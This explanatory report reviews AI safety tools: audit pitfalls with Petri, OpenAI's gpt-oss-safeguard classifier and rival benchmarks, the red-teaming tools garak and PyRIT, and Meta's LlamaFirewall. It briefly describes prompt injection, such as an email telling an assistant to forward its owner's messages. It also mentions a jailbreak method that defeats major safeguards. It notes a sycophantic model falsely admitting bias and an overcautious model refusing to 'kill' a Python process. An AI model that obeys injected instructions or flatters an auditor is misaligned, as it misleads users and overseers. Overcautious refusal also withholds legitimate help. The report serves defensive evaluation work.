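Auditors can also get misleading results by asking leading questions. Suppose a model divides a grant fairly between two scientists, one of whom has been rude to it, and the auditor then asks whether the rudeness might have influenced the decision. A model that tends to agree with people may say it was biased when it wasn't, and a careless judge will record that answer as proof. The auditor could check for actual bias by running the same task many times with and without the rude messages and comparing how the model divides the money.

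An audit's results can also depend on what information the auditor has. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether a Petri auditor would find more bad behaviour if it had real code or records of the tested model's past actions, which might make its scenarios more convincing. In some cases, the auditor drew out less of the behaviour it was looking for when it had the code, and the researchers found no convincing benefit from the records. They concluded that automated audits are sensitive to the conditions of the experiment.

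Those conditions vary widely between studies. *AuditBench* used 106 of Petri's scenarios and stopped each conversation after 15 turns. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) took the 181 scenarios in version 2.0, removed 32 that didn't suit its purposes, and used a random 50 of the rest for some experiments. It allowed 30 turns but didn't let the auditor go back and try again.

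A reported failure rate depends on how researchers count conversations that the auditor rewinds. If a model refuses to help with a crime twice and agrees after the second rewind, a researcher can report whether it helped in the last version of the conversation, whether it helped in any version, or the share of versions in which it helped. The first two measures count this as a failure, while the third gives 33%. Souly and colleagues kept the three measures separate for this reason. A company that publishes a Petri score without stating which measure it used leaves out a choice that could triple the result.

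## Do free safety classifiers protect the products that use them?

Free classifiers protect products to some extent, but they miss a good deal of harmful text and flag some harmless text. The best documented is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In a test that a competitor published in November 2026, its smaller version caught about two thirds of harmful requests. The main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard is that a business can write its own rules, which most older classifiers don't allow.

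### How gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy

A traditional classifier learns from labelled examples. A company that wants to block harassment collects thousands of messages, pays people to mark the ones that count as harassment, and trains the classifier on the results. The classifier learns what the marked messages have in common, but the training data doesn't include the rule people used to mark them. If the company changes the rule, it has to label new examples and train the classifier again.

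A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard supplies its own rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and a text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict along with its reasoning. OpenAI made it by further training gpt-oss, its general-purpose open-weight model, and released versions with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

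One of OpenAI's suggested users is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends giving each policy an instruction, definitions, criteria and examples, so the forum might write this:

- **Instruction:** Answer 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it does not.
- **Definition:** A cheat is software that gives a player an advantage the game's makers did not intend.
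- **Criteria:** A post breaks the rule if it offers a cheat or explains how to get one. A post that only complains about cheats does not.
- **Examples:** "Selling an aiming tool, message me" is 1. "I'm sick of losing to cheaters" is 0.

Suppose a player then writes, "The guy who beat me last night could see through walls. Where do people even get that stuff?" A filter that searches for words about cheating would probably flag the post. gpt-oss-safeguard should return 0, because the player neither offers a cheat nor explains how to get one. If the moderators find that such questions attract sellers, they can add "or asks where to get one" to the criteria. The same post should then get a 1, without any retraining.

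The policy still needs careful writing. According to the guide, it should avoid words such as "usually", and policies of 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best in early testing, although the model can handle about 10,000. Checking a text against several policies at once makes the verdicts slightly less accurate.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the ordinary gpt-oss models. In the first test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores, which reflect both missed violations and false alarms.

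| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test (F1) | ToxicChat, a public test (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

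The 46.3% score understates how often the model is right on a single policy. If there were five policies and the model's errors were independent, it would be right about 86% of the time on each one (0.86^5 ≈ 0.47). OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so nobody can do this calculation with the real number.

The extra training added 11 to 14 percentage points in the first test, but only 2.5 to 4.2 points in the other two. The larger model was hardly better than the smaller one, so a firm that can only afford to run the smaller model gives up little.

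Safety Reasoner scored about six points above the larger public model in the first test. OpenAI therefore gave away a model closely related to its internal tool and kept the stronger version. The nonprofit ROOST, which helped with the release, was less careful about this distinction. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* said the released model was already used in "some of the most consequential products for safety".

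OpenAI was frank that it had seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommended that approach for more complex risks. It also warned that the model can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need a closer look, and it sometimes lets the user see an answer while the check is still running.

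The model's written explanations can also be wrong. OpenAI found that they may include invented content, such as wording that doesn't match the policy. A moderator who has to justify a ban should therefore check the policy rather than copy the explanation.

### What other people's tests found

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and the University of Melbourne, is the hardest independent test so far. The researchers wrote 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy had simple rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, much as the gaming forum might let moderators describe a cheat to warn people about it. The third based its rules on invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data. To pass, a model had to name every rule the conversation broke, usually about six, and no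 others.

| Model and method | Simple rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading the whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, reading the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, checking one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is alarming because real policies have many exceptions. But the model did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and arranged the relevant parts of the policy for it. It seems to handle most rules well enough individually but fail when it has to combine them. The policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules, so checking each rule separately would take an average of 29 requests per conversation, and OpenAI already considers the model slow.

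The pass mark was also stricter than most businesses need. A model that found five of the six broken rules failed the test, but a chatbot company would still have known to block the answer.

A rival developer's comparison is less favorable to OpenAI's models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) introduced a free classifier from the AI company Reflection, trained for 14 fixed categories of harm. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe texts, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 62.3% for the larger. Iris caught 93.2% of harmful chatbot answers, while OpenAI's models caught only 35.4% and 31.0%. Iris also needed about a third of the computing, partly because it writes no reasoning, whereas the smaller OpenAI model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens before each verdict.

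Reflection tested its own product on its own benchmark with its own policy, so some advantage was almost inevitable. The 5% limit also favors Iris, because reasoning models tend to give near-certain verdicts either way, so their threshold is hard to adjust. With a 10% limit, the smaller OpenAI model caught 67.4% of harmful answers. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's own warning that a purpose-trained classifier can do better.

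Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no filter to sell, tested 33 systems in *BELLS-O*. Qwen3Guard, a free classifier from Alibaba, performed best on requests. In its strict setting, it caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. gpt-oss-120b, which has no safety specialisation, caught 93.5% of the harmful requests. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard was also tested but was not in the leading group.

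These scores are so high partly because the researchers left out borderline cases. Reflection's benchmark included them, and the strict version of Qwen3Guard flagged 29.3% of its safe requests. Some of the difference is due to Qwen3Guard applying its own policy rather than Reflection's. Even so, a business that read only the first result would expect almost no false alarms, when it might get thousands.

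A classifier can perform badly when the policy it was trained on differs from the policy of the product using it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's own rules. On 1,000 random posts, the best general-purpose model had an F1 score of 0.60 when it was given the full policy, while Bluesky's existing system had 0.22. Meta's Llama Guard scored only 0.14, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap with the general-purpose model it came from. Only 27 of the random posts were harmful, so the exact scores are uncertain. The study didn't cover gpt-oss-safeguard, but its results support OpenAI's decision to let users supply the policy.

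### ROOST and the missing users

ROOST worked with OpenAI for months before the release. It collected developers' requirements, tested the model and helped write the user guide. It also started the ROOST Model Community, where people share advice on using open models for online safety.

OpenAI helps pay for this work. It was one of the four companies behind ROOST's first fundraising, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). ROOST (2025) also named the Knight Foundation and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among its founding partners. OpenAI's launch post quoted ROOST's chief technology officer praising the model as "skillful at understanding different policies", but OpenAI funds ROOST, which had also worked on the release.

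But ROOST has done more than promote OpenAI's product. In October 2026 it added a much smaller rival, PolicyLM, which also reads a written policy and is fast enough for live chat. The accompanying post, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), warned developers about models so slow or expensive that a team can review only a fraction of its content. gpt-oss-safeguard is an obvious candidate for that warning.

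No outside platform appears to have announced that it runs gpt-oss-safeguard in a live product, though OpenAI named Discord and two smaller companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, as early testers. By contrast, ROOST lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action* describes the best public evidence of outside interest in gpt-oss-safeguard, a hackathon that ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face organised in December 2025. There may be private users, since companies can download the model without telling anyone and many prefer not to reveal which filter they use. If there are none, the tests show only how well the model could protect a product.

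### Do open weights help attackers?

The week after the release, Nolan reported two worries among security experts. One was that attackers who have a classifier's weights can look for its weak points in private, and the attacks they develop sometimes work on closed models too. The other was that businesses might feel safer than they are.

OpenAI's technical report gives some support to the worry about attackers. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models ignore their instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard followed its instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size, and OpenAI did not know why. The test was run as a chat, which is not how OpenAI wants people to use gpt-oss-safeguard. But the weakness could well carry over to the intended use, because a business puts its policy where the instructions go and the suspicious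 text where the user's message goes.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that defeated the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He thought free classifiers were still useful against less determined people. This answer is convincing for the gaming forum, where most rule-breakers are bored or angry and won't put in the work to study a neural network, but it is less reassuring for a service that has to stop someone seeking help with a weapon.

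Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that openness might cause "short-term pain" but expected it to lead to stronger defences. That will happen only if someone publishes an improved version and businesses install it. ROOST celebrated that nobody can ever withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard. This protects users if OpenAI loses interest, but it also means nobody can recall a version with a known weakness. Attackers do at least lack the policy, which each business can keep private and change whenever it likes.

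Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful, and its owner installs the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. If the classifier performs as it did in Reflection's test, it will catch about 6,600 of the 10,000 harmful requests and miss 3,400. It will also flag 49,500 harmless requests, so nearly nine out of ten flags will be mistakes. The classifier still does a lot of good, but an owner who believes it has solved the problem and cancels other protections to save money could end up with a more dangerous product than before.

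Publishing a filter's error rates may prevent this mistake better than publishing its weights, because few small firms can learn anything from weights. OpenAI published error rates for its image classifier for child abuse but kept the weights private. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the published test results as rare in a field that had relied on a few opaque classifiers. Camille François, a co-author, is ROOST's founding president, so the praise again comes from an organisation that OpenAI funds. Applicants for access to the classifier must also show that they can review flagged images and report them to the authorities, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), whereas a company can install gpt-oss-safeguard without having anyone to read what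 it flags.

### Was OpenAI competing with Anthropic?

Nolan also reported that unnamed sceptics suspected OpenAI of wanting to weaken one of Anthropic's selling points. Claude was popular with businesses partly because of its reputation for strong safety controls, including classifiers that check text against a written set of rules. In July 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated Anthropic's share of business use at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%.

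Competition with Anthropic probably played some part in OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, but the tool is an odd way to win customers because it works with any company's model. A bank could use it to check Claude's answers without paying OpenAI. The release may have improved OpenAI's reputation among business customers without giving them a practical reason to switch.

The tool is more closely connected to OpenAI's own gpt-oss models. A business that runs one of these models on its own computers has to provide its own filter, and may be unwilling to use the model without one. OpenAI came close to saying this in 2026, when it published ready-made policies for the classifier and wrote that developers should have both capable models and the tools to deploy them safely. The classifier therefore complements OpenAI's models, which gives the company a selfish reason to want it to work.

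### The teen-safety policies

OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (24 March 2026) introduced six policies for products that teenagers use. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful ideas about bodies, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI developed them with help from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, and everyone.ai, which studies AI and children. A developer can paste a policy into gpt-oss-safeguard and start filtering.

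OpenAI was already facing legal action over harm to young users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. The policies appeared roughly halfway between that lawsuit and the case the eight state attorneys general brought in October 2026.

Given these dates, the states' lawsuit cannot have prompted the policies, although OpenAI could have seen such a case coming. The Raine lawsuit may have prompted them, or OpenAI may have planned them before that case was filed, since it also had to review research on teenagers and consult outside experts.

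None of the six policies is specifically about suicide or emotional dependence on a chatbot, though everyone.ai later wrote its own policy on overreliance. All six are for other companies' products, so they didn't change ChatGPT. They would have been a poor remedy for what the Raines alleged, but they could have helped OpenAI look attentive to teenagers' safety, and they could still protect teenagers who use other chatbots.

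### Who is responsible when the filter fails?

OpenAI leaves the important decisions to the businesses that use its tools. These businesses choose the policy and decide what to do with each verdict. When OpenAI announced the teen policies, it called them a starting point, not a guarantee, and described developers as "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products.

There is a good case for this division of labour. The Columbia Convening's participants also wanted product builders to control their own filters, because builders know who their users are. If a business runs an open-weight model on its own computers, OpenAI cannot see the conversations, so only the business can filter them. The business took on that responsibility when it chose an open-weight model, and the classifier helps the business meet it.

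The case is weaker when a business rents its model. Suppose a small company builds a homework app on a rented model and filters the answers with one of the teen policies. The model keeps encouraging a pupil to skip meals, in gentle language that the filter misses. The company could rewrite the policy, but only the model's maker can train the model to stop. If the maker can answer such complaints by pointing to a free filter, it has less reason to fix the model.

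Writing the policy is also difficult. OpenAI admits that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and that its published policies do not include everything it uses internally. The homework company has perhaps three employees and none of OpenAI's specialists. If the classifier fails, the company has little claim against OpenAI, because the Apache 2.0 licence provides the classifier without a warranty and disclaims most liability. The licence covers only the classifier, so it does not protect the maker of the rented model from complaints about that model.

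### What a nonprofit gave away

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, had no commercial chatbot to promote when it released a classifier called WildGuard in June 2024. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) explains that WildGuard judges whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused. Detecting refusals helps developers find models that are too cautious, such as one that won't tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program.

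Ai2 published the WildGuard model, its code and 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 categories of risk. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard but not the examples it trained on, possibly for good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of users whose messages were among them. But outsiders can check WildGuard's examples for missing kinds of abuse and reuse them. Ovalle and colleagues reused them to train Iris, and used WildGuard's test questions to compare Iris with other models. Ai2's work therefore contributed to a better filter two years later, including for businesses that have never heard of WildGuard.

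Ai2's researchers also had reason to want attention, since they depend on citations and funding, and Dziri's claim that WildGuard matched GPT-4 rests on Ai2's own tests. But WildGuard gave small developers a capable free filter for common harms 16 months before gpt-oss-safeguard appeared. For those harms, OpenAI added less than its announcement might suggest.

gpt-oss-safeguard added more for businesses with unusual rules. WildGuard's categories are fixed, so the gaming forum could not have used it to find people selling cheats. An earlier free model, ShieldLM, let users supply their own rules, but Zhang and colleagues found that it never identified the right set of broken rules in their simplest test, even when it checked the rules one at a time. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model identified the right set in 46.5% of cases.

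## Do the tools stay in use after the announcement?

Some do. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft were still publishing new versions of garak and PyRIT, their programs for attacking AI models to test them, years after the first versions came out. OpenAI stopped developing Safety Gym, a set of safety tests, within two years of releasing it. A tool seems to last longer when its maker needs it for its own work or builds it into a product it sells. It is harder to find out whether outsiders use a tool, because most figures that companies quote don't measure use directly.

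### What the usual figures measure

A GitHub star takes one click, and the person who gives it may never install the program. In April 2023 AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a task by itself, collected 111,967 stars after demonstrations spread on social media. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 programs for building AI agents. AutoGPT had about nine code contributors for every 1,000 stars, while LangChain, which had grown more steadily, had 41. Some stars are also fake. The paper cites an earlier study that identified six million suspected fakes given between 2019 and 2024.

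Downloads are closer to use, but many of them involve no human decision. Software teams often check each change to their code on a fresh virtual computer, which has to install its tools every time. If a company's checks include PyRIT and its 20 programmers each make five changes per working day, it installs PyRIT 100 times a day, or 2,200 times in a month with 22 working days. The consultancy page Rubinlake's *PyRIT* gives about 80,000 downloads for the 30 days to 30 September 2026, and about 36 such companies could produce that number. The count keeps rising even if the employee who set up the checks has left and nobody reads the reports. Rubinlake suggests running PyRIT in scheduled jobs, but warns that experts still have to interpret the results and decide what to fix first.

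The download count can also understate use. A bank that downloads PyRIT once and copies it to 500 computers adds one download to the total.

Code contributions show that people cared enough about a tool to work on it. In February 2026 the review site AppSec Santa listed 71 contributors to garak, about 10 per 1,000 stars. Cankurt's *PyRIT*, on the same site, listed 117 for Microsoft's program, about 34 per 1,000 stars. Neither figure separates the company's employees from outsiders, and someone who fixes one spelling mistake counts as much as someone who works on the program for a year. Contributors are also a small and unusual group of users. A hospital could test its chatbot with garak every week without sending Nvidia any code.

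Citations in research papers show that researchers know about a tool, and sometimes that they used it. But a paper may cite a tool only to criticise it or to list it among similar work, and most businesses don't publish papers.

Named users are better evidence, since a journalist or researcher can ask them whether they still use the tool. xAI, for example, has published audit results from Petri. But companies choose which users to name, and they rarely announce when one stops using the tool. OpenAI named early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, which doesn't show that any of them kept using it.

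The most useful figure would be the number of faults people found with the tool and then fixed. It is also the hardest to get, because a bank whose chatbot has leaked account numbers will usually fix it quietly. Microsoft's testers report using PyRIT on more than 100 of the company's AI products and finding weaknesses faster with it. Their account is much more informative than a count of stars, but it comes from the tool's maker and doesn't show how many weaknesses Microsoft would have missed with another program.

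### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 for research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Simulated robots try to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. Safety Gym records a reward for progress and, separately, a cost for unsafe acts. The aim is to earn the highest average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, d:

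maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Suppose the cost limit is 25. One training method produces a robot that earns a reward of 20 with a cost of 60, and another produces a robot that earns 15 with a cost of 24. The first robot gets more done, but only the second stays within the limit. Researchers could run a new method on the same tasks as older methods and see whether it earned more reward without exceeding the limit.

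VentureBeat reported that researchers at OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had used Safety Gym to measure their methods. Two years after its release, an OpenAI spokesperson told the site that many researchers had used it, but nobody was actively developing it because "there hasn't been a sufficient need for additional development". The spokesperson thought it might still be useful later, but OpenAI closed its robotics team around that time, so its own need for simulated robots had probably shrunk.

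Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that Safety Gym seemed less like "ethics washing" than "wishful thinking". He doubted the approach of listing what a machine must not do and letting it find any solution the list allows. A self-driving car that has learned only to avoid collisions might drive two centimetres from other cars all day. Designers can add a rule about distance, but they can't foresee every bad solution the car might find. His objection would still apply if OpenAI had updated Safety Gym every month.

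Safety Gym is no longer being developed, but it served its purpose, which was to let researchers compare methods. Those comparisons remain in the published papers whether or not the software still runs on a new computer. In 2023 a team at Peking University published Safety-Gymnasium, which rebuilt the tests on newer software and added more. The open code made it easier for the team to continue the work without OpenAI.

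Abandoning a filter is more serious. Attackers keep inventing new attacks on chatbots, so a classifier that its maker stops updating catches fewer of them, and the businesses that installed it may not notice. The maker should at least tell its users when it stops. Microsoft did something like this with Counterfit, a program it released in 2021 for attacking older kinds of AI. When Microsoft (2024) introduced PyRIT, it explained that Counterfit was still useful for those systems but did not meet its needs for testing generative AI.

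### Four tools in late 2026

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, Meta's Purple Llama, PyRIT and garak have been available for between two and three and a half years.

| Tool | First release | Most recent release | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | June 2023 | 0.18.0, autumn 2026 | Nvidia and outside contributors |
| Purple Llama | December 2023 | LlamaFirewall 1.0.3, 29 May 2025 (still the newest version of that program in May 2026) | Meta |
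| PyRIT | February 2024 | 1.2.1, autumn 2026 | Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors |
| Gemma Scope | Summer 2024 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Google DeepMind |

Garak has the longest record of regular updates. piwheels' *garak* lists 28 versions between June 2023 and March 2025. Garak now has more than 190 probes, each testing for a particular kind of failure, according to Nvidia's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. By default, it collects five answers to each prompt, because a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

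These updates matter because developers have trained their models to resist famous jailbreaks, so a model that passes tests using them may still be vulnerable to new ones. Rubinlake's *Garak* reports the maintainers' own warnings that a pass rate alone reveals little and that nobody should rely on one more than six months old. Garak mostly evaluates answers with keyword searches or a classifier, so a person has to check whether an apparent failure is real.

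Outsiders have shown some interest in garak. Red Hat, which sells software to businesses, has published an article and a video on how to use it. Nvidia has promised to contribute to garak "in the long term". The promise alone is weak evidence, but Nvidia has also built garak into NeMo Auditor, a testing product that some customers can already try. If garak's probes became outdated, that product would get worse.

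Microsoft has a similar reason to maintain PyRIT. Its own testers use the tool, and Microsoft has built it into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its service for developing AI products. Foundry's customers may therefore use PyRIT without choosing it. This is real use, but it is weak evidence that they would have picked PyRIT over garak.

Purple Llama has a less encouraging record. Willison writes in *Announcing Purple Llama* that it began as a guide to responsible use, the Llama Guard classifier and a set of cybersecurity tests. He was disappointed that the project mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI will read, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's messages.

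Meta eventually addressed this problem with LlamaFirewall, which it released in April 2025 and which combines several defences. The Hacker News (2025) described one part that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, another that inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed its goal, and a third that tries to stop AI agents from writing insecure code. But piwheels' *llamafirewall* lists 13 versions released between 23 April and 29 May 2025, and none after that as of 13 May 2026. People, or their automated checks, were still installing it when PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* recorded 6,256 downloads in a month, in an undated count taken while the last version was still current.

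LlamaFirewall has gone a year without a new version, but Meta may not have abandoned it. Small programs sometimes need no changes, and Meta can update LlamaFirewall's classifiers separately. Meta also still documents its injection detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, beside its newer Muse models. The pause is still worrying because LlamaFirewall has to recognise new attacks. Meta's priorities had also changed. *Life After Llama* describes Meta's move from the open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, which worried developers who had built on Llama. Meta has since released open-weight models again, so it may have a reason to revive the tools that accompanied the earlier ones.

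Each sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope works on the activations of one particular model, so the original set, made for Gemma 2, is no use for studying Gemma 3. Google DeepMind had to train a new set for Gemma 3, and researchers will need another for each later model they want to study in the same way. The original set can still support research on Gemma 2.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* predicted that projects like Gemma Scope could "significantly benefit AI safety research in the long term". Google DeepMind's own interpretability team later became less hopeful about sparse autoencoders, the method behind Gemma Scope. In March 2025 it reported that they had done worse than a simpler classifier, trained directly on the activations, at detecting users' harmful intentions, and it decided to give research on them lower priority. The company still released the larger Gemma Scope 2 nine months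 later, and outsiders may find uses for it that the team did not. But people should judge it by what they discover with it, since even its makers doubted how useful the method would be.

### Fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are an older example of tools that people can install without solving their problem. IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool help developers check whether a model treats groups of people differently. A lender could use one to compare how often its model approves loans for men and for women.

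*The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compared six toolkits, including these three, and found several gaps between what they offered and what practitioners said they needed in a focus group, interviews and a survey. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues watched practitioners work and asked them to think aloud. They concluded that toolkits should do more to help people apply the results to their own product and discuss them with colleagues.

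This help matters because measuring a disparity is often easier than deciding what to do about it. Suppose the lender's toolkit shows that the model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. Someone must still choose whether to aim for equal approval rates or equal rates of mistaken rejection, because a model often can't achieve both. That person must also explain the choice to managers, and the lender may have to accept lower profits.

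A toolkit can even narrow people's attention. In *"Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?"* (2023), Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and studied how they worked. The toolkits both helped and hurt their work, and much of the effect depended on the person and the employer. A practitioner might look more carefully at unequal results because a toolkit displays them, or might treat a good score as proof that the model can do no other harm.

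Newer safety tools could easily have the same effect. A company that runs garak before each launch may look harder for jailbreaks and pay less attention to whether its chatbot gives bad medical advice.

### What happens when a company hands a tool over

Companies sometimes try to keep a tool going by giving it to an independent organisation, as Anthropic did with Petri. The best evidence on what this achieves comes from PyTorch. In September 2022 Meta transferred control of it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with a board that included Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

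Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied contributions by 4,138 people from April 2020 to September 2023. The transfer changed who controlled PyTorch but not who could use it, since the program was free and open source before and after. To separate the transfer's effect from general trends, the researchers compared how different groups of contributors changed over time, with contributors to TensorFlow, Google's rival program, as a further comparison.

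Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher, while Meta's rose briefly and then dropped sharply. Overall, the number of contributors increased only slightly. Osborne's summary of an earlier version of the study reported no net increase in activity.

The outside increase came from chip makers. App developers and cloud providers, which use PyTorch without adapting it to a product such as a chip, contributed at the same rate as before. Yue and Nagle explain the difference as a "hold-up" problem. A chip maker has to write special code to make PyTorch run well on its chips. While Meta had sole control, it could have dropped support for those chips after the chip maker had done the work. An app developer faces little of this risk because it relies on the ordinary commands that everyone uses, which Meta was unlikely to change much.

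Meta's employees had made more than 70% of all changes to the code, while the 72 main outside companies had made about 7%, so a small change in Meta's effort could outweigh a large change in theirs. If those companies made 25% more changes, they would add about 1.8% to the total. A drop of about 2.6% in Meta's changes (1.8 ÷ 70) would cancel that out.

The study has some limits. Meta had discussed the plan privately for over two years, so a few companies may have changed their behaviour before the announcement. Meta also kept considerable practical control, since as late as July 2024 only its employees could give final approval to changes. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no part in the analysis.

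Petri is much smaller than PyTorch, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests who might help maintain a donated safety tool. A company that sells a testing service based on Petri would be like a chip maker, because a change to Petri could break its product. It might contribute more now that Anthropic no longer controls the code. A chatbot company that runs one audit before each launch is more like an app developer and will probably contribute no more than before, even if Petri's independence makes people trust it more. If Anthropic's engineers gradually moved on to other work, Meridian Labs would need money to replace them.

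### Which tools would exist without companies?

The UK's AI Security Institute built Inspect, the framework Petri now runs on, for its own tests of models from competing companies. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools in a closed environment, scores the answers and keeps a record. The institute made the code public in May 2024 so that others could use it too.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had built its own testing platform, Vivaria, but has since begun moving to Inspect and recommended it for new projects. This is good evidence of Inspect's quality, because METR had to give up software it already knew. Inspect also shows that a public body can produce a widely used safety tool, and that a company's tool may depend on a publicly built one.

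Garak began outside a large company as well. Leon Derczynski, whose name is still in its copyright notice, started it in 2023, and the code later moved to Nvidia's GitHub account. Garak already existed when Microsoft launched PyRIT, and Microsoft cited it as existing work. Without PyRIT, many of its users could have turned to garak, although Rubinlake recommends supplementing garak with PyRIT or manual testing for attacks that span several messages. Without Purple Llama, small developers would have waited longer for a free classifier, but the Allen Institute for AI published one, WildGuard, about six months after Llama Guard.

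Gemma Scope would have been much harder to replace. Anyone could download Gemma 2 and train sparse autoencoders on it, but Google DeepMind reported that training its first set took about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter version of the model. The company also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 20,000 one-terabyte drives. Few university groups could have paid for this, though a government could have.

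Companies may therefore add more by paying for expensive work and upkeep than by coming up with the original idea. Derczynski could start garak without Nvidia, but keeping more than 190 probes up to date takes years of less exciting work. Public funding doesn't guarantee that work either. If ministers cut the AI Security Institute's budget, Inspect's users would have to find someone else to maintain it, just as Safety Gym's users did.

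## What evidence would separate a contribution from publicity?

Suppose two companies publish the same safety classifier with the same announcement, but one mainly wants to reduce harm and the other mainly wants good press. An outsider can tell them apart only if one makes a sacrifice that the other would be unwilling to make. Economists and political scientists call such an action a costly signal.

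### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses how governments and AI companies could use costly signals to make their intentions believable. CSET describes four types of costly signal, which Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, derived by asking whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on the sender following through. The last column of the table applies each type to a safety tool.

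| Type | When the sender pays | Does following through change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Paying engineers to prepare the code for outsiders |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the money | Depositing money that the company gets back as it maintains the tool |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Paying staff to fix faults every year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising five years of updates |

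Many real signals combine several types. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Building the base is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost.

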